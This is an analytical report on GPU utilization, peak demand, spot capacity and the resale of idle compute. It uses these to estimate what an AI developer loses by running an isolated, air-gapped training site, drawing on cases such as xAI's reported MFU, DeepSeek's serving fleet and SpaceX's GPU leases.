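Zhang and Liao cite a review that reports GPU utilization of 25–50% at companies including Alibaba, SenseTime and Microsoft. This was probably a fair summary of clusters that trained many small models on older chips, but it is a weak guide to utilization at a modern AI developer. The range may also combine different measures of utilization, since it covers several companies.

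Acme is closer to current practice because its users were developing large language models. *Harvest* (2026) reports that on Kalos, one of the Acme clusters, half of the GPUs had more than 75% of their memory in use. On a major cloud provider's inference cluster, average memory use was 43%. The difference fits the pattern that large language model jobs fill their chips better than a mix of smaller services does. But memory use doesn't measure how much computing a GPU is doing, because a model waiting for requests takes up almost as much memory as one answering them.

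Ordinary companies report very low utilization. Zhang and Liao cite a 2026 Cast AI report that found an average of 5% across more than 23,000 clusters. Cast AI sells software that reduces such waste, so it has an interest in finding low utilization. Most of its customers are also not AI developers.

In VentureBeat's September survey, the *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of companies running AI in production said their GPUs sit idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August. The September survey had 102 qualified respondents in total, so the margin of error is at least eight percentage points.

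The respondents worked for organizations with at least 100 employees or advised them as consultants. They gave their own estimates and may not all have meant the same thing by "idle". Only 22% of the organizations rigorously track the return on their AI hardware, which suggests that many don't monitor it closely. The survey is reasonable evidence that many businesses believe they have bought or rented too many GPUs. It provides very little evidence about AI laboratories, whose researchers usually plan more experiments than their machines can run.

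### xAI's 11%

One of the few figures for a leading AI developer is for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Information reported that xAI's MFU was recently around 11% and that the company had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. It cited a person who had seen the MFU figure in an internal memo, which Business Insider had reported on earlier.

xAI's 11% MFU does not mean that 89% of its GPUs were idle, because MFU measures arithmetic. NVIDIA, which designs the chips, averaged about 20% on its own large clusters, roughly twice xAI's figure. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to get above 40%, and that 11% was appallingly low.

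Idle GPUs could still explain part of the low figure, depending on how xAI calculated it. If the company divided its useful arithmetic by the peak speed of all its GPUs, including those without a job, the 11% combines MFU with the allocation rate. For example, 70% of the GPUs running at an MFU of 16% would give 11% overall. The Information partly attributes low utilization in the industry to quiet periods when researchers study their results, which would fit this reading. But the article describes the measure simply as MFU, so the 11% can't be used to estimate how many GPUs were in use.

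The same confusion appears in *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. It quotes Anjney Midha, founder of the AI infrastructure company AMP, who said xAI's GPU utilization may be below 10%. The article then claims that a cluster with an MFU of 10% leaves 90% of its computing power idle. By that logic, 28% of Google's computing power would have been idle in the training run that reached an MFU of 72%, even though all 1,024 chips were at work.

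Huxiu also quotes Josh You, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, as writing that frontier laboratories do not yet use most AI compute. The article takes this as evidence that the laboratories are hoarding chips, but You probably meant that other companies use most of the world's supply. That could be true even if every laboratory kept all its own chips busy, so the quotation is not good evidence of idleness. Huxiu also doesn't give a count of unused chips at any laboratory.

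There is better evidence that xAI had trouble with one site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which owns xAI, faced delays and mismatched chips when it connected the Colossus 1 data center to its other sites. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The owner of an isolated site could not easily rent it out, because a new tenant would first need access to it.

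### The measured rates

Only rows with the same measure are comparable, and even then the jobs and the waiting times may differ.

| Cluster and owner | Date | Size | Shared or dedicated | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI fleet, Alibaba (Li and colleagues) | Six months of 2025 | 155,410 accelerators | One company, shared by 81 departments | Allocation rate | 68% with high-priority jobs only, 93% with all jobs |
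| Two research clusters, Meta (Kokolis and colleagues) | Published 2024 | About 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs | One company, shared by its researchers | Probably allocation rate | 83% and 85% |
| TPU fleet, Google (Wongpanich and colleagues) | Published 2025 | Not stated | One company, shared by its teams | Scheduling goodput | Over 95% |
| University cluster (Sheinberg and colleagues) | Ten days in fall 2024 | 319 GPUs | One university, shared by 12 departments | Average SM activity of the whole cluster | 29% |
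| Online inference, Alibaba (Li and colleagues) | Six months of 2025 | Part of the 155,410 | One company, shared by its departments | Median SM utilization | 6% |
| University cluster (Lei and colleagues) | February–March 2026 | 756 GPUs | One university, shared by its researchers | Active share of time in jobs of two hours or more | 61% |
| Kalos, Shanghai laboratory (*Harvest*) | 2023 | Part of Acme's 4,704 GPUs | Language model development | GPU memory in use | Over 75% on half of the GPUs |
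| Large clusters, NVIDIA (Pedersen and colleagues) | Published 2026 | Not stated | One company | MFU | About 20% |
| All GPUs, xAI (The Information) | Not stated | About 500,000 GPUs | One company | MFU | About 11% |

### What keeps a cluster busy

Ownership seems to explain little of the difference between busy and idle clusters. Alibaba's allocation rate on the same machines is 68% without low-priority jobs and 93% with them. Meta and Google also keep their fleets well occupied without relying on outside customers, although at all three companies many teams share the machines and no part of the fleet is isolated from the rest.

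The scheduler's rules matter more. Teams at Runway, which develops video-generation models, used to reserve GPUs and leave some of them idle, a common problem. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) describe in *No Idle GPUs* how the company began lending these GPUs to jobs that can be interrupted. In their example, three teams have reserved 152 GPUs but are using only 88, or 58%. The other 64 can run experiments and tests until those teams want them back.

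Runway's utilization rose by more than 20 percentage points without new tenants. Kafonek and Dorsey don't define the measure or give the level before or after, so their claim that Runway's utilization is about twice the industry norm is hard to assess. Still, the increase is similar to the 25 points that low-priority jobs add at Alibaba.

Lending works only if there are enough jobs that can wait. The scheduler can't fill a gap if the queue is empty or if every job in it needs more GPUs than are free. Queue depth is therefore the most important condition for a high allocation rate, but it isn't sufficient. Grosof and colleagues cite supercomputers that were poorly filled despite deep queues.

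The US Department of Energy's supercomputers would be a useful comparison for a closed AI site. Each has a single operator, and scientists compete for time on it, so there is usually plenty of work waiting. The department's computing centers publish utilization figures in their annual operational assessments. High utilization would be strong evidence that a site can stay busy without selling spare hours to outsiders, provided that the supercomputers' jobs resemble an AI developer's.

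Once every machine has a job, the mix of jobs largely determines how active the chips are. Long training runs and batch inference keep them busier than serving or interactive work. A developer that moves its training to an isolated site and leaves its serving outside may therefore see higher chip activity at the site than it had across the combined fleet. This would not mean that isolation had reduced the number of machines it needed, because the site's average would simply exclude the less active serving chips.

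Physically separate clusters can still share servers. Runway keeps its research and its customer service in different clusters, partly so that a faulty research job can't disrupt the service. Dorsey and Kafonek (2026) report in *Borrowing the Night* that customer demand can fall to less than half its peak each day. Runway then moves servers to the research cluster, which takes 20 to 60 minutes, and moves them back before the next peak. An air gap would probably prevent these daily moves.

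An isolated site therefore has to find enough interruptible work inside its own boundary to keep its accelerators busy. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators and urgent jobs occupy 6,800 of them on average, the same share as at Alibaba. To reach an allocation rate of 93%, the site needs enough interruptible work to occupy another 2,500 around the clock. If security rules keep half of that work outside, the rate falls to 80.5%, and the developer needs at least 1,250 more accelerators elsewhere to run the excluded work.

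## What does a closed site lose when it cannot borrow capacity at peaks?

A site with a good average allocation rate can still run out of machines on its busiest day. A tenant of a pooled cloud can then rent burst capacity, which is extra machines from the larger pool for a few hours or weeks. An isolated cluster can't do this, because outside machines aren't allowed to join it. Its owner can build enough machines for the peak and leave some idle the rest of the time, delay some of the work, or refuse some of it.

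Under heavy load, providers that serve customers may also answer every request at lower quality. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as shortening prompts or sending requests to compressed models that need less hardware. An isolated site could do the same, but its researchers presumably want to use the best model they have.

### How far demand rises above the average

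Requests from people follow the working day. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 3.54 billion requests made over four months to Alibaba's cloud service for AI models. Demand peaked in the afternoon and dropped steeply in the early morning, especially for a code-completion model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) puts the quietest time between 6 and 8 a.m. and the busiest between 3 and 4 p.m., with a second, lower plateau in the evening.

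The number of idle machines depends on how far the peak exceeds the average. On one public marketplace for AI models, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times as much traffic as the quietest (Zhu, 2026, *Spot Markets for AI Inference*). A fleet with just enough machines for that busiest hour would have 45% more than average demand requires, and would be 69% busy on average. With a 10% safety margin, it would have 59% more and be 63% busy. These figures appear to describe a typical day over a month, so a site built for its single busiest day would have even more idle machines.

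*Aryl* (2022) describes an earlier case of this cycle, a company's inference cluster that was about 65% busy on average and nearly 95% busy at its peak, which lasted about four hours each night. The peak was about 1.46 times the average, almost the same ratio as on Zhu's marketplace.

Delaying work can remove much of this excess. A smooth daily wave with a peak 2.6 times its trough has a peak 1.44 times its average, which is very close to Zhu's figure. On such a wave, only 14% of the day's work lies above the average. If the operator could move that 14% from the busy half of the day to the quiet half, the site would need only enough machines for the average load. But at the busiest hour, nearly a third of the arriving work would have to be deferrable, which only a site with plenty of batch work could manage.

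### DeepSeek's 278 servers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published details of its serving system in 2025. Over 24 hours at the end of February, its two main models used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. Each server had eight NVIDIA H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China.

If DeepSeek had reserved all 278 servers for customers around the clock, the idle share would have been

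1 − 226.75 / 278 = 18.4%

or about 51 servers with 410 GPUs. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, those idle GPUs would cost nearly $20,000 a day, or $7.2 million a year. DeepSeek avoided much of this cost because it moved servers to research and training at night, as The Decoder reported.

DeepSeek's peak was 1.23 times its average, well below the 1.45 on Zhu's marketplace. However, DeepSeek counted the servers assigned to its models, not the requests they received. If an operator gives up servers cautiously in the evening, its server count will vary less than its customers' demand. For this reason, and because the account covers only one day, 18% is better read as a low estimate of the capacity a serving fleet would leave idle without other work at night.

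### Bursts of minutes and changes over months

Demand also varies within the hour. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.31 million requests over 213 days from an organization that gave more than 3,000 people access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Chat traffic followed working hours and weekdays, but API requests came in dense, irregular bursts, probably because software sent most of them.

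Alibaba's records have a similar split, and most of the bursts come from a few large customers. Requests to a role-playing model, which people mostly use by hand, stayed steady all day. Requests to Alibaba's largest general model were bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady by Thursday.

Short bursts probably require far fewer extra machines than the daily cycle does. *From Tokens to Energy Flexibility* (2026) replayed three 15-minute stretches of the BurstGPT record on two GPUs, each running a small model. The results supported keeping 10% of capacity free, which means 11% more machines than the average load needs. This is limited evidence, but a larger site should need proportionally less spare capacity for bursts because it combines demand from more users.

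Longer records from Azure also suggest that slow changes matter more. *DualScale* (2026) averaged a week of requests over windows from a tenth of a second to nearly three hours. The variation shrank only slightly in the longer windows, whereas it would have almost vanished if requests had arrived independently at a constant rate. Slow changes are easier to plan for than sudden ones. In *AI Greenferencing* (2025), the number of requests in one 15-minute period correlated with the number in the next at more than 0.994. An operator can therefore anticipate a peak, but still needs enough machines to serve it.

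Forecasts for the next 15 minutes don't help a company decide how large a site to build. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) followed a platform with thousands of models from April 2025 to April 2026. Daily requests grew until late summer and fall, then declined into early 2026, while the daily and weekly cycles continued throughout. A site sized for demand in the fall of 2025 would have had idle machines a few months later, even at the busiest hour of the day, whereas a cloud tenant without a long contract could have rented fewer machines.

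### 1,000 servers, and 1,500 for one month

Research demand also has peaks, but their timing depends on projects rather than the time of day. Before a release, staff may run many final training jobs and safety tests at once. They may also need to test a promising result from a small model at a much larger scale before the company commits to it.

Suppose a site normally needs 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, but needs 1,500 for one month a year. Its average need is 1,042 servers. If it owns all 1,500, it uses 69% of them on average and owns 44% more servers than it needs on average.

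The comparison changes slightly in dollar terms because a rented machine costs more per hour than an owned one. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, a comparison of chips, uses a cost of $1.30 an hour for an H100 owned by a large cloud company, based on surveys from August 2025. At that rate, the extra 500 servers would cost about $45.6 million a year to own. Renting the same number for one month at AWS's price of $5.19 an hour for a reserved H100 would cost about $15.2 million.

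A company should own a machine if its yearly cost is less than the rent for the hours of use. With a cost of c per hour and a need for the machine during a fraction f of the year, owning becomes cheaper when the rental price exceeds

c / f

If a site needs extra capacity for one month a year, renting it is cheaper than owning it as long as the hourly rental price is below twelve times the hourly cost of owning, or $15.60. AWS charges a third of that, so renting would still be cheaper if the price doubled.

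A developer can also buy fewer than 1,500 servers and spread the extra work over the following months. The table shows only the costs beyond those of the first 1,000 servers. The wait times apply if all jobs run in order of arrival.

| Arrangement | Average use of owned servers | Added yearly cost | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 1,500 | 69% | $45.6 million | None |
| Own 1,250 and let work wait | 83% | $22.8 million | 6 days |
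| Own 1,100 and let work wait | 95% | $9.1 million | 11 days |
| Own 1,000 and rent 500 for a month | 100% | $15.2 million | None, if the servers are available |

If the researchers can tolerate delays of up to 11 days, an isolated site can own 1,100 servers and let jobs wait, which costs less than renting extra servers. But the backlog would take four months after the peak to clear, and ordinary jobs would wait behind it. If ordinary jobs went first, the last of the extra work would finish four months late, which could delay a release.

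If no work can wait, the isolated site has to own all 1,500 servers and pays $30 million a year more than one that rents. Since the first 1,000 servers cost about $91 million, that extra cost is 29% of the renting developer's total spending.

The loss also depends on how useful the extra 500 servers are in the other eleven months. At AWS's price, owning is cheaper than renting if the developer values each otherwise idle GPU-hour at more than about $0.95, or 73% of its cost. A developer with a long list of worthwhile experiments may well value the hours that highly, and would then buy the servers even if it could rent instead.

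### Peaks that come more often

The advantage of renting shrinks quickly as peaks become more frequent. If the same site needed its extra 500 servers for six two-week tests, it would use them for 23% of the year. The rental price above which owning is cheaper would fall from $15.60 to $5.63, just above what AWS charges. Renting would then save under $4 million a year instead of $30 million.

Renting helps even less with a peak that returns every day. At Nebius's on-demand price of $4.50, an owner with costs of $1.30 should rent only the machines it needs for less than seven hours a day. On the smooth daily wave, these are the last 12% of the machines needed at the peak. The site should own the rest even if it is allowed to rent, so a ban on renting would hardly affect how it handles the daily cycle.

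Renting for a few hours also takes time to arrange. Jaiswal and colleagues report that starting a model on new machines takes about ten minutes if a copy is already in the same region, and about two hours if it has to come from another region. By then, a short peak may be over. A developer could start earlier, since daily peaks are predictable, but would pay for the machines while the model loads.

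Distance also limits renting, because a developer can't simply add 500 servers in a distant cloud to a large training run on its own 1,000. It would have to move the whole run to the cloud, or send smaller experiments there to free its own servers for the run. If the run and most of the experiments use protected weights, the developer can't move the run and can send out only a few of the experiments.

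### When the cloud has nothing to rent

The calculation so far assumes that a cloud has 500 servers ready when the developer wants them, which was a poor assumption for much of 2026. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). This probably wasn't meant literally, because AWS was still reserving a little capacity for on-demand customers. But 500 servers contain 4,000 GPUs, and that is a lot to request for a month in such a market.

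Within about two months, the market had changed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers for rent. In early December, brokers said that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of servers they had rented, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Faisal's (2026) summary of that report, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, explains that developers had signed long contracts to secure scarce chips and kept paying for them when training paused.

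These developers could rent for short periods, but they bought enough capacity for their peaks because they feared that nothing would be available later. If such a company moved to an isolated site, it could no longer let others use its idle servers, but it wouldn't need more servers for its peaks.

The rapid change also makes burst capacity hard to value for a site that will take years to build. Suppose the developer expects to be able to rent its 500 servers in only one year out of two. The option to rent is then worth at most half of the $30 million a year, because in the other years the developer either misses its deadline or has to own the servers. Shortages are also likely to come when the developer needs the servers, since AI companies' demands probably rise together.

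Scarcity also raises prices, but AWS's price would have to triple before owning became cheaper than renting for a one-month peak. H100 contract prices rose far less than that up to March. For a large temporary need, then, the main risk is that the developer can't get the machines at any listed price.

### Companies that ration their customers

AI developers that can rent cloud capacity still restrict their customers' use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has one limit for each five-hour window and another for each week. The first restricts short, intense use and the second sustained use (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*). Neither limit depends on the time of day, so they restrict peak demand only indirectly.

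In August 2026, Anthropic extended a temporary increase in Claude Code's weekly limit but warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) reports that the company then made a 25% increase permanent from September 14. Anthropic rents an entire data center from SpaceX, yet it still has to limit each customer's use. A closed site that set similar limits for its researchers would be following common practice.

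Limits can also shift demand to a different time. Vonk schedules heavy work for just after the weekly limit resets. If every customer's limit reset at once, this habit would create a new peak, so a site that gives its researchers weekly quotas should spread the resets over the week.

Providers can also use prices to encourage users to delay work. Several large providers charge half the standard price for batches of requests that may take up to a day. Zhu found that at the end of October 2026, the median price of priority service was twice the standard price on one platform that routes requests to many providers. At least one provider has charged less at off-peak hours. An isolated site has no paying customers, but it could charge its research teams' budgets in the same way.

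Some refusals are unplanned. In the BurstGPT record, an average of more than 5% of chat requests to the ChatGPT model failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to bursts that filled the GPUs' memory. The record is several years old and comes from one small provider, so it is weak evidence of failure rates today, but it shows that requests failed even with access to a large cloud.

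### Research sites and AI agents

A site used only for internal research has no customers, so it avoids the largest regular cause of idle machines in these records. Its staff would still use models more by day than by night, but their requests may be a small part of the work, and training runs and batches of experiments can continue overnight.

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could bring a different kind of peak. Nixon and colleagues found that the typical time between a user's requests fell toward early 2026, and suggest that agents may be part of the reason. The gaps were shortest for a model that people mainly use for coding and agents. Xiang and colleagues found that a few large customers cause most bursts. This could be a problem for an internal site, which might have only a few research teams, each running thousands of agents.

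Suppose that 5,000 agents each need a model's answer 20% of the time and otherwise wait for experiments or run other programs. If they act independently, about 1,000 need an answer at any moment, and by the formula for pooled demand, a site that can serve 1,066 at a time would run short only 1% of the time. But if all 5,000 need answers at the same time when a training run ends, the site would need nearly five times that capacity to serve them together.

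Building for that peak would rarely be worthwhile. If each answer takes a minute, the site with room for 1,066 requests at once could finish all 5,000 in about five minutes, and the last agents would start about four minutes late. The operator could also stagger the agents' starts. A four-minute delay matters little to an agent whose experiment will run for hours, but the delays would add up for agents that need hundreds of answers in a row and repeatedly send their requests at the same time.

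## What are interruptible capacity and the resale of idle machines worth?

A developer that builds enough machines for its busiest month may not need many of them in the other eleven. On an ordinary site, it could rent out the surplus and do some of its own work cheaply on other companies' idle machines, but on an isolated site it can do neither.

### How spot capacity works

In a spot market, cloud providers sell their headroom at a discount and may take it back at short notice. They have already paid for the machines, so they gain from any price above the cost of the extra electricity and wear. The machines still serve as headroom because providers can reclaim them when a full-price customer needs them.

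AWS gives spot customers a two-minute warning before interrupting their machines, and Google Cloud gives about 30 seconds. AWS advertises discounts of up to 90%, but that is the maximum across all its machine types and a poor guide to the price of a popular GPU in a shortage.

When the provider takes back an interruptible machine, the buyer's job waits for another one and resumes from its last checkpoint. The buyer pays for the restart and for repeating the work done since that checkpoint, so the effective price is higher than the listed one.

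Let p be the spot price per hour, λ the number of interruptions per paid hour, τ the hours between checkpoints, δ the time it takes to save one, and r the time it takes to restart. An interruption destroys half an interval of work on average, so the share of paid time that yields lasting progress is roughly

g = 1 − δ/τ − λ(τ/2 + r)

and a useful hour costs p / g. Frequent checkpoints take up time and rare ones put more work at risk. The best interval is τ = √(2δ/λ).

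Suppose an H100 costs $1.80 an hour on the spot market, 60% less than Nebius's on-demand price of $4.50. The provider interrupts the job every five hours on average, a checkpoint takes one minute, and a restart takes 15. The best interval between checkpoints is about 24 minutes, g is 87%, and a useful hour costs $2.07, which reduces the discount from 60% to 54%. With a two-minute warning, the job could save its state just before it loses the machine, and a useful hour would cost about $1.90.

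Large jobs do much worse because they stop whenever the provider reclaims any one of their servers. If a job needs 64 servers at once, and each is interrupted every five hours at a different time, the job would stop about every five minutes and never get through a 15-minute restart. Even if each server lasted 100 hours on average, a useful hour would cost about $2.59 per GPU, assuming a replacement is always available. If none is, the other 63 servers sit idle while the buyer pays for them.

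Spot capacity may also be unavailable for hours. The buyer pays nothing then, but its job makes no progress as the deadline approaches. Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Be Late*, propose a system that tracks the job's progress and rents on-demand machines at full price when the job falls behind the pace needed to finish on time. The system cut costs by 27–84%, depending on the workload and the deadline.

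In the example above, suppose the job needs 100 useful hours on one GPU within 150 hours, and spot capacity is available half the time. The job gets 75 spot hours, which yield 65 useful hours and cost $135. The remaining 35 hours run on demand and cost $157. The total of $292 is 35% less than the $450 that on-demand capacity alone would cost.

### Which AI work could use it

Spot capacity suits work that splits into small, independent pieces. A developer could use it to filter training data, run experiments on one or two servers, test a finished model on thousands of separate questions, or generate text in bulk. The largest training runs can't use it, because they need thousands of chips at once for months. Live serving can use it only if enough other machines stay available to take over the requests.

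Reinforcement learning is partly suited to interruptible capacity. The model first makes many attempts at a task, and the developer then uses the results to adjust the weights. The attempts are independent, so if a machine is lost, only a few of them are lost with it, but the adjustment usually needs a group of machines that all remain available throughout.

Even before a developer moves to an isolated cluster, security rules limit the work it can run on spot machines. Testing a model or generating text with it requires the model's weights, and RAND's Level 3 already bars machines that store weights from serving other organizations. The developer can still use spot machines for work that doesn't involve protected weights, such as data processing and small experiments, if it is willing to let the data and research ideas leave the secure site.

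A large developer also saves less than the full discount, because it would not otherwise pay the on-demand price. A useful spot hour costs $2.07, which is only 12% less than SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price for an H100 and more than the $1.30 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates for an H100 owned by a large cloud company.

Suppose a developer with 10,000 H100s on one-year contracts had also kept 500 spot GPUs usefully busy all year. Replacing the spot GPUs with contract machines would cost an extra $1.2 million a year, or 0.6% of the $206 million it pays for the 10,000. If the spot price were only $1.00, the extra cost would be about 2.5%. Losing access to spot capacity is a minor cost for a developer of this kind.

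### What resale would recover

The seller's side can matter much more. If a fraction i of a site's machine-hours is idle, and the owner sells those hours at a fraction d of their full cost, resale recovers

i × d

of the site's cost. With 20% idle and a price of half the cost, that is 10%. Without resale, a useful hour on this site costs 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much as a machine-hour. With resale, it costs 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times as much, so resale removes half of the extra cost.

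The site with 1,500 servers that needs the last 500 for only one month a year has 31% of its machine-hours idle. Sublet at half their cost, those hours would bring in about $21 million a year, or 15% of the site's $137 million annual cost. Owning those 500 servers costs less than renting 500 from AWS for the busy month if the owner can sublet the idle time for more than $0.95 per GPU-hour, the break-even point calculated earlier. At March's contract price of $2.35, building for the peak and subletting the idle hours would have been the cheapest arrangement, but an isolated site can't sublet its machines.

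### SpaceX rents out its surplus

The largest documented case is SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. *从拒绝到加码*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays The Information's account of how the business began. GPU utilization at Colossus, xAI's first large data center, was below 40% in 2025, though the article doesn't define the measure. Utilization was still low in spring 2026, and xAI had older H100s that were inefficient for training its Grok models.

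Anthropic's lease, at $1.25 billion a month, began in May 2026. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its public share sale, the lease covers about 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs at both Colossus sites and runs through May 2029. The price works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the first site's chips include H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s, so the price isn't directly comparable with an H100 contract. But even if SpaceX's average GPU cost three times as much to own as SemiAnalysis's H100, d would be about 1.35, so SpaceX was probably selling its surplus at a profit.

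Google later agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 NVIDIA chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Kaohoon International's *SpaceX Expands Compute Revenue with $6.3 Billion Reflection AI Partnership* describes a smaller contract, also with SpaceX, for Reflection AI, a developer of open models. In September, after a further contract with an unnamed customer, SpaceX's finance chief put the total at $41.1 billion a year, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026).

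| Customer | GPUs | Monthly payment | Payments start | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (SpaceX) | About 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2026, at a reduced rate until July | $5.27 |
| Reflection AI (Kaohoon International) | Not stated | $150 million | July 2026 | Unknown |
| Google (Tech Times) | About 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 | $11.46 |
| Unnamed (ServerNews, 李) | Not stated | $1.11 billion | December 2026 | Unknown |

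These four contracts add up to $41.2 billion a year, practically all of the total. Google's hourly price is more than twice Anthropic's. Newer chips may explain part of the difference, but Google's price is high even compared with the $8.50 Nebius charges for a B200 on demand.

Compute leasing is now a large part of SpaceX's business, though some reports exaggerate it. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts it at more than half of the company's revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for the AI segment, out of $14.6 billion in total, but that segment also includes Grok and the social network X. Under their contracts, Anthropic and Reflection AI owed about $4.2 billion for the quarter, or 29% of total revenue, and Google had not yet started paying.

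Only part of this is resale of idle machines. The Deep Dive quotes SpaceX's original filing as describing the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". The amended filing refers instead to "a portion of the compute capacity". By the fall, SpaceX was installing about 420,000 more GPUs near Memphis, and 李 reports that the new capacity is meant for outside customers, including the one whose contract starts in December. SpaceX had begun to build machines to rent out, as a cloud provider does, so only the first leases are good evidence of what surplus machines are worth.

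Those leases also date from an unusual moment. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, says Anthropic was so short of capacity that it counted peak-hour use more heavily against its subscribers' limits. He thinks SpaceX probably wanted the revenue partly to impress investors before its shares went on sale. A seller whose customers were less short of capacity would get a lower price.

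Renting machines out can also make their owner less tolerant of waste. Udinmwen reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, warned engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offense, because other companies would pay to rent them. On a site with no outside customers, an idle GPU has no market price, and managers may be slower to notice the waste.

### Meta as seller and buyer

Meta has considered the same business. The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from July 1, 2026 that the company was building a cloud business to sell its excess capacity, though the plans could change. Eight days later, Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reported that Meta's chief executive had confirmed it was exploring the idea. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was in talks with Anthropic over a lease worth up to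 $10 billion over two years. That would be at most about $417 million a month, a third of what Anthropic pays SpaceX.

By December, Meta was also close to signing a five-year lease of Google's chips from Crux AI, a venture backed by the investment firm Blackstone and Google's parent company, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*. The lease would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and Meta was negotiating another large deal with Google's cloud business.

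The two sets of talks are compatible, because a company can have too many machines this year and expect too few next year, or have spare machines that its next models can't use well. SpaceX, for example, had a surplus partly because its H100s were poorly suited to training Grok. The Meta reports are therefore weak evidence of how much of its fleet is idle. Neither reported deal was final, and no public figure existed for the capacity Meta might sell.

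### Shortages and gluts

Buyers gain most from idle machines in a glut, and sellers gain most in a shortage. In a shortage, providers can sell nearly everything at full price, so they have little spot capacity left and may reclaim it often. A developer without access to the spot market therefore loses little, but losing the right to resell its own idle machines is expensive because they would fetch a high price. In a glut, spot machines are cheap and plentiful, and surplus machines are hard to sell.

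The market moved toward a glut in the fall of 2026, as startups sublet servers they didn't need. A few companies, such as SF Compute, have run marketplaces where holders of reserved GPU time can resell their spare hours. Sellers need the original provider's permission, and each new seller pushes the price down.

An isolated site that could otherwise sell 20% of its hours would lose revenue equal to 27% of its cost at SpaceX's prices (0.20 × 1.35), or 5% if those hours sold for a quarter of their cost.

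### Gaps that are too short to sell

The i in the formula includes only idle hours that somebody would buy. SpaceX sold machines it expected not to need for months or years. Most idle time at a well-run site comes in shorter periods, and the owner needs time to hand each machine over, clear its memory afterward and restart its own work.

Suppose 18.4% of a site's capacity is idle, the same share as DeepSeek's servers would have had without other work at night, and the idle time comes in eight-hour gaps. If handing the machines to a customer takes an hour and taking them back takes another, the owner can sell six of the eight hours. Selling those hours at half of what they cost would recover about 7% of the site's cost. Much shorter gaps are worthless to outside customers. At Ant Group, 41% of the idle GPU time on little-used models came in periods of an hour or less, and two one-hour handovers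 would use up all of it.

The price is also likely to be low at night, because many companies have idle machines then and the only buyers are those with batch work or customers in distant time zones.

Longer leases bring the owner better prices but reduce its flexibility. After the first three months, SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and the filing mentions that SpaceX could then use the capacity for its own work. Ninety days is quick enough for a planned training run but not for a sudden peak in research. Headroom leased out for months can't absorb such a peak, but an owner can take back capacity sold on the spot market within minutes.

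### Developers that turn tenants away

Many developers would keep outsiders off their machines even if foreign states posed no threat. When xAI's executives suggested selling idle capacity in 2025, Musk refused because he feared people would stop taking xAI seriously as an AI laboratory, according to 李. After he changed his mind in 2026, he told staff the arrangement was temporary. By November, Udinmwen had reported Musk's warning that renting out computing power might become more profitable than developing new AI.

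The owner may also help a competitor. Anthropic's models compete with Grok, and Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX machines mainly to serve its subscribers. If the machines help Anthropic win customers from Grok, SpaceX gains less than the rent. A developer that believes it is ahead of its rivals has even more reason to leave a machine idle rather than let them use it.

xAI also faced a technical obstacle because it had not designed its systems for several customers to share securely, so one tenant's data could have leaked to another. 李 reports that xAI has since solved this. The work takes time, however, and would hardly be worthwhile for a developer with only a few idle servers.

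These refusals affect how much of the loss to attribute to isolation. In 2025, xAI had a badly underused data center, an outside network connection and eager potential customers, but it earned nothing from resale, so isolating the site that year would not have reduced its resale income. In 2026, isolation would have prevented the Anthropic lease.

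## How many spare machines does an isolated site need for failures?

Even a site with a constant workload needs spare machines, because some machines are always broken. In a pooled cloud, the provider can replace a failed server with any free one of the same type. An isolated site has to keep its own spares, and the slower its repairs, the more spares it needs.

### From a failed chip to a restarted job

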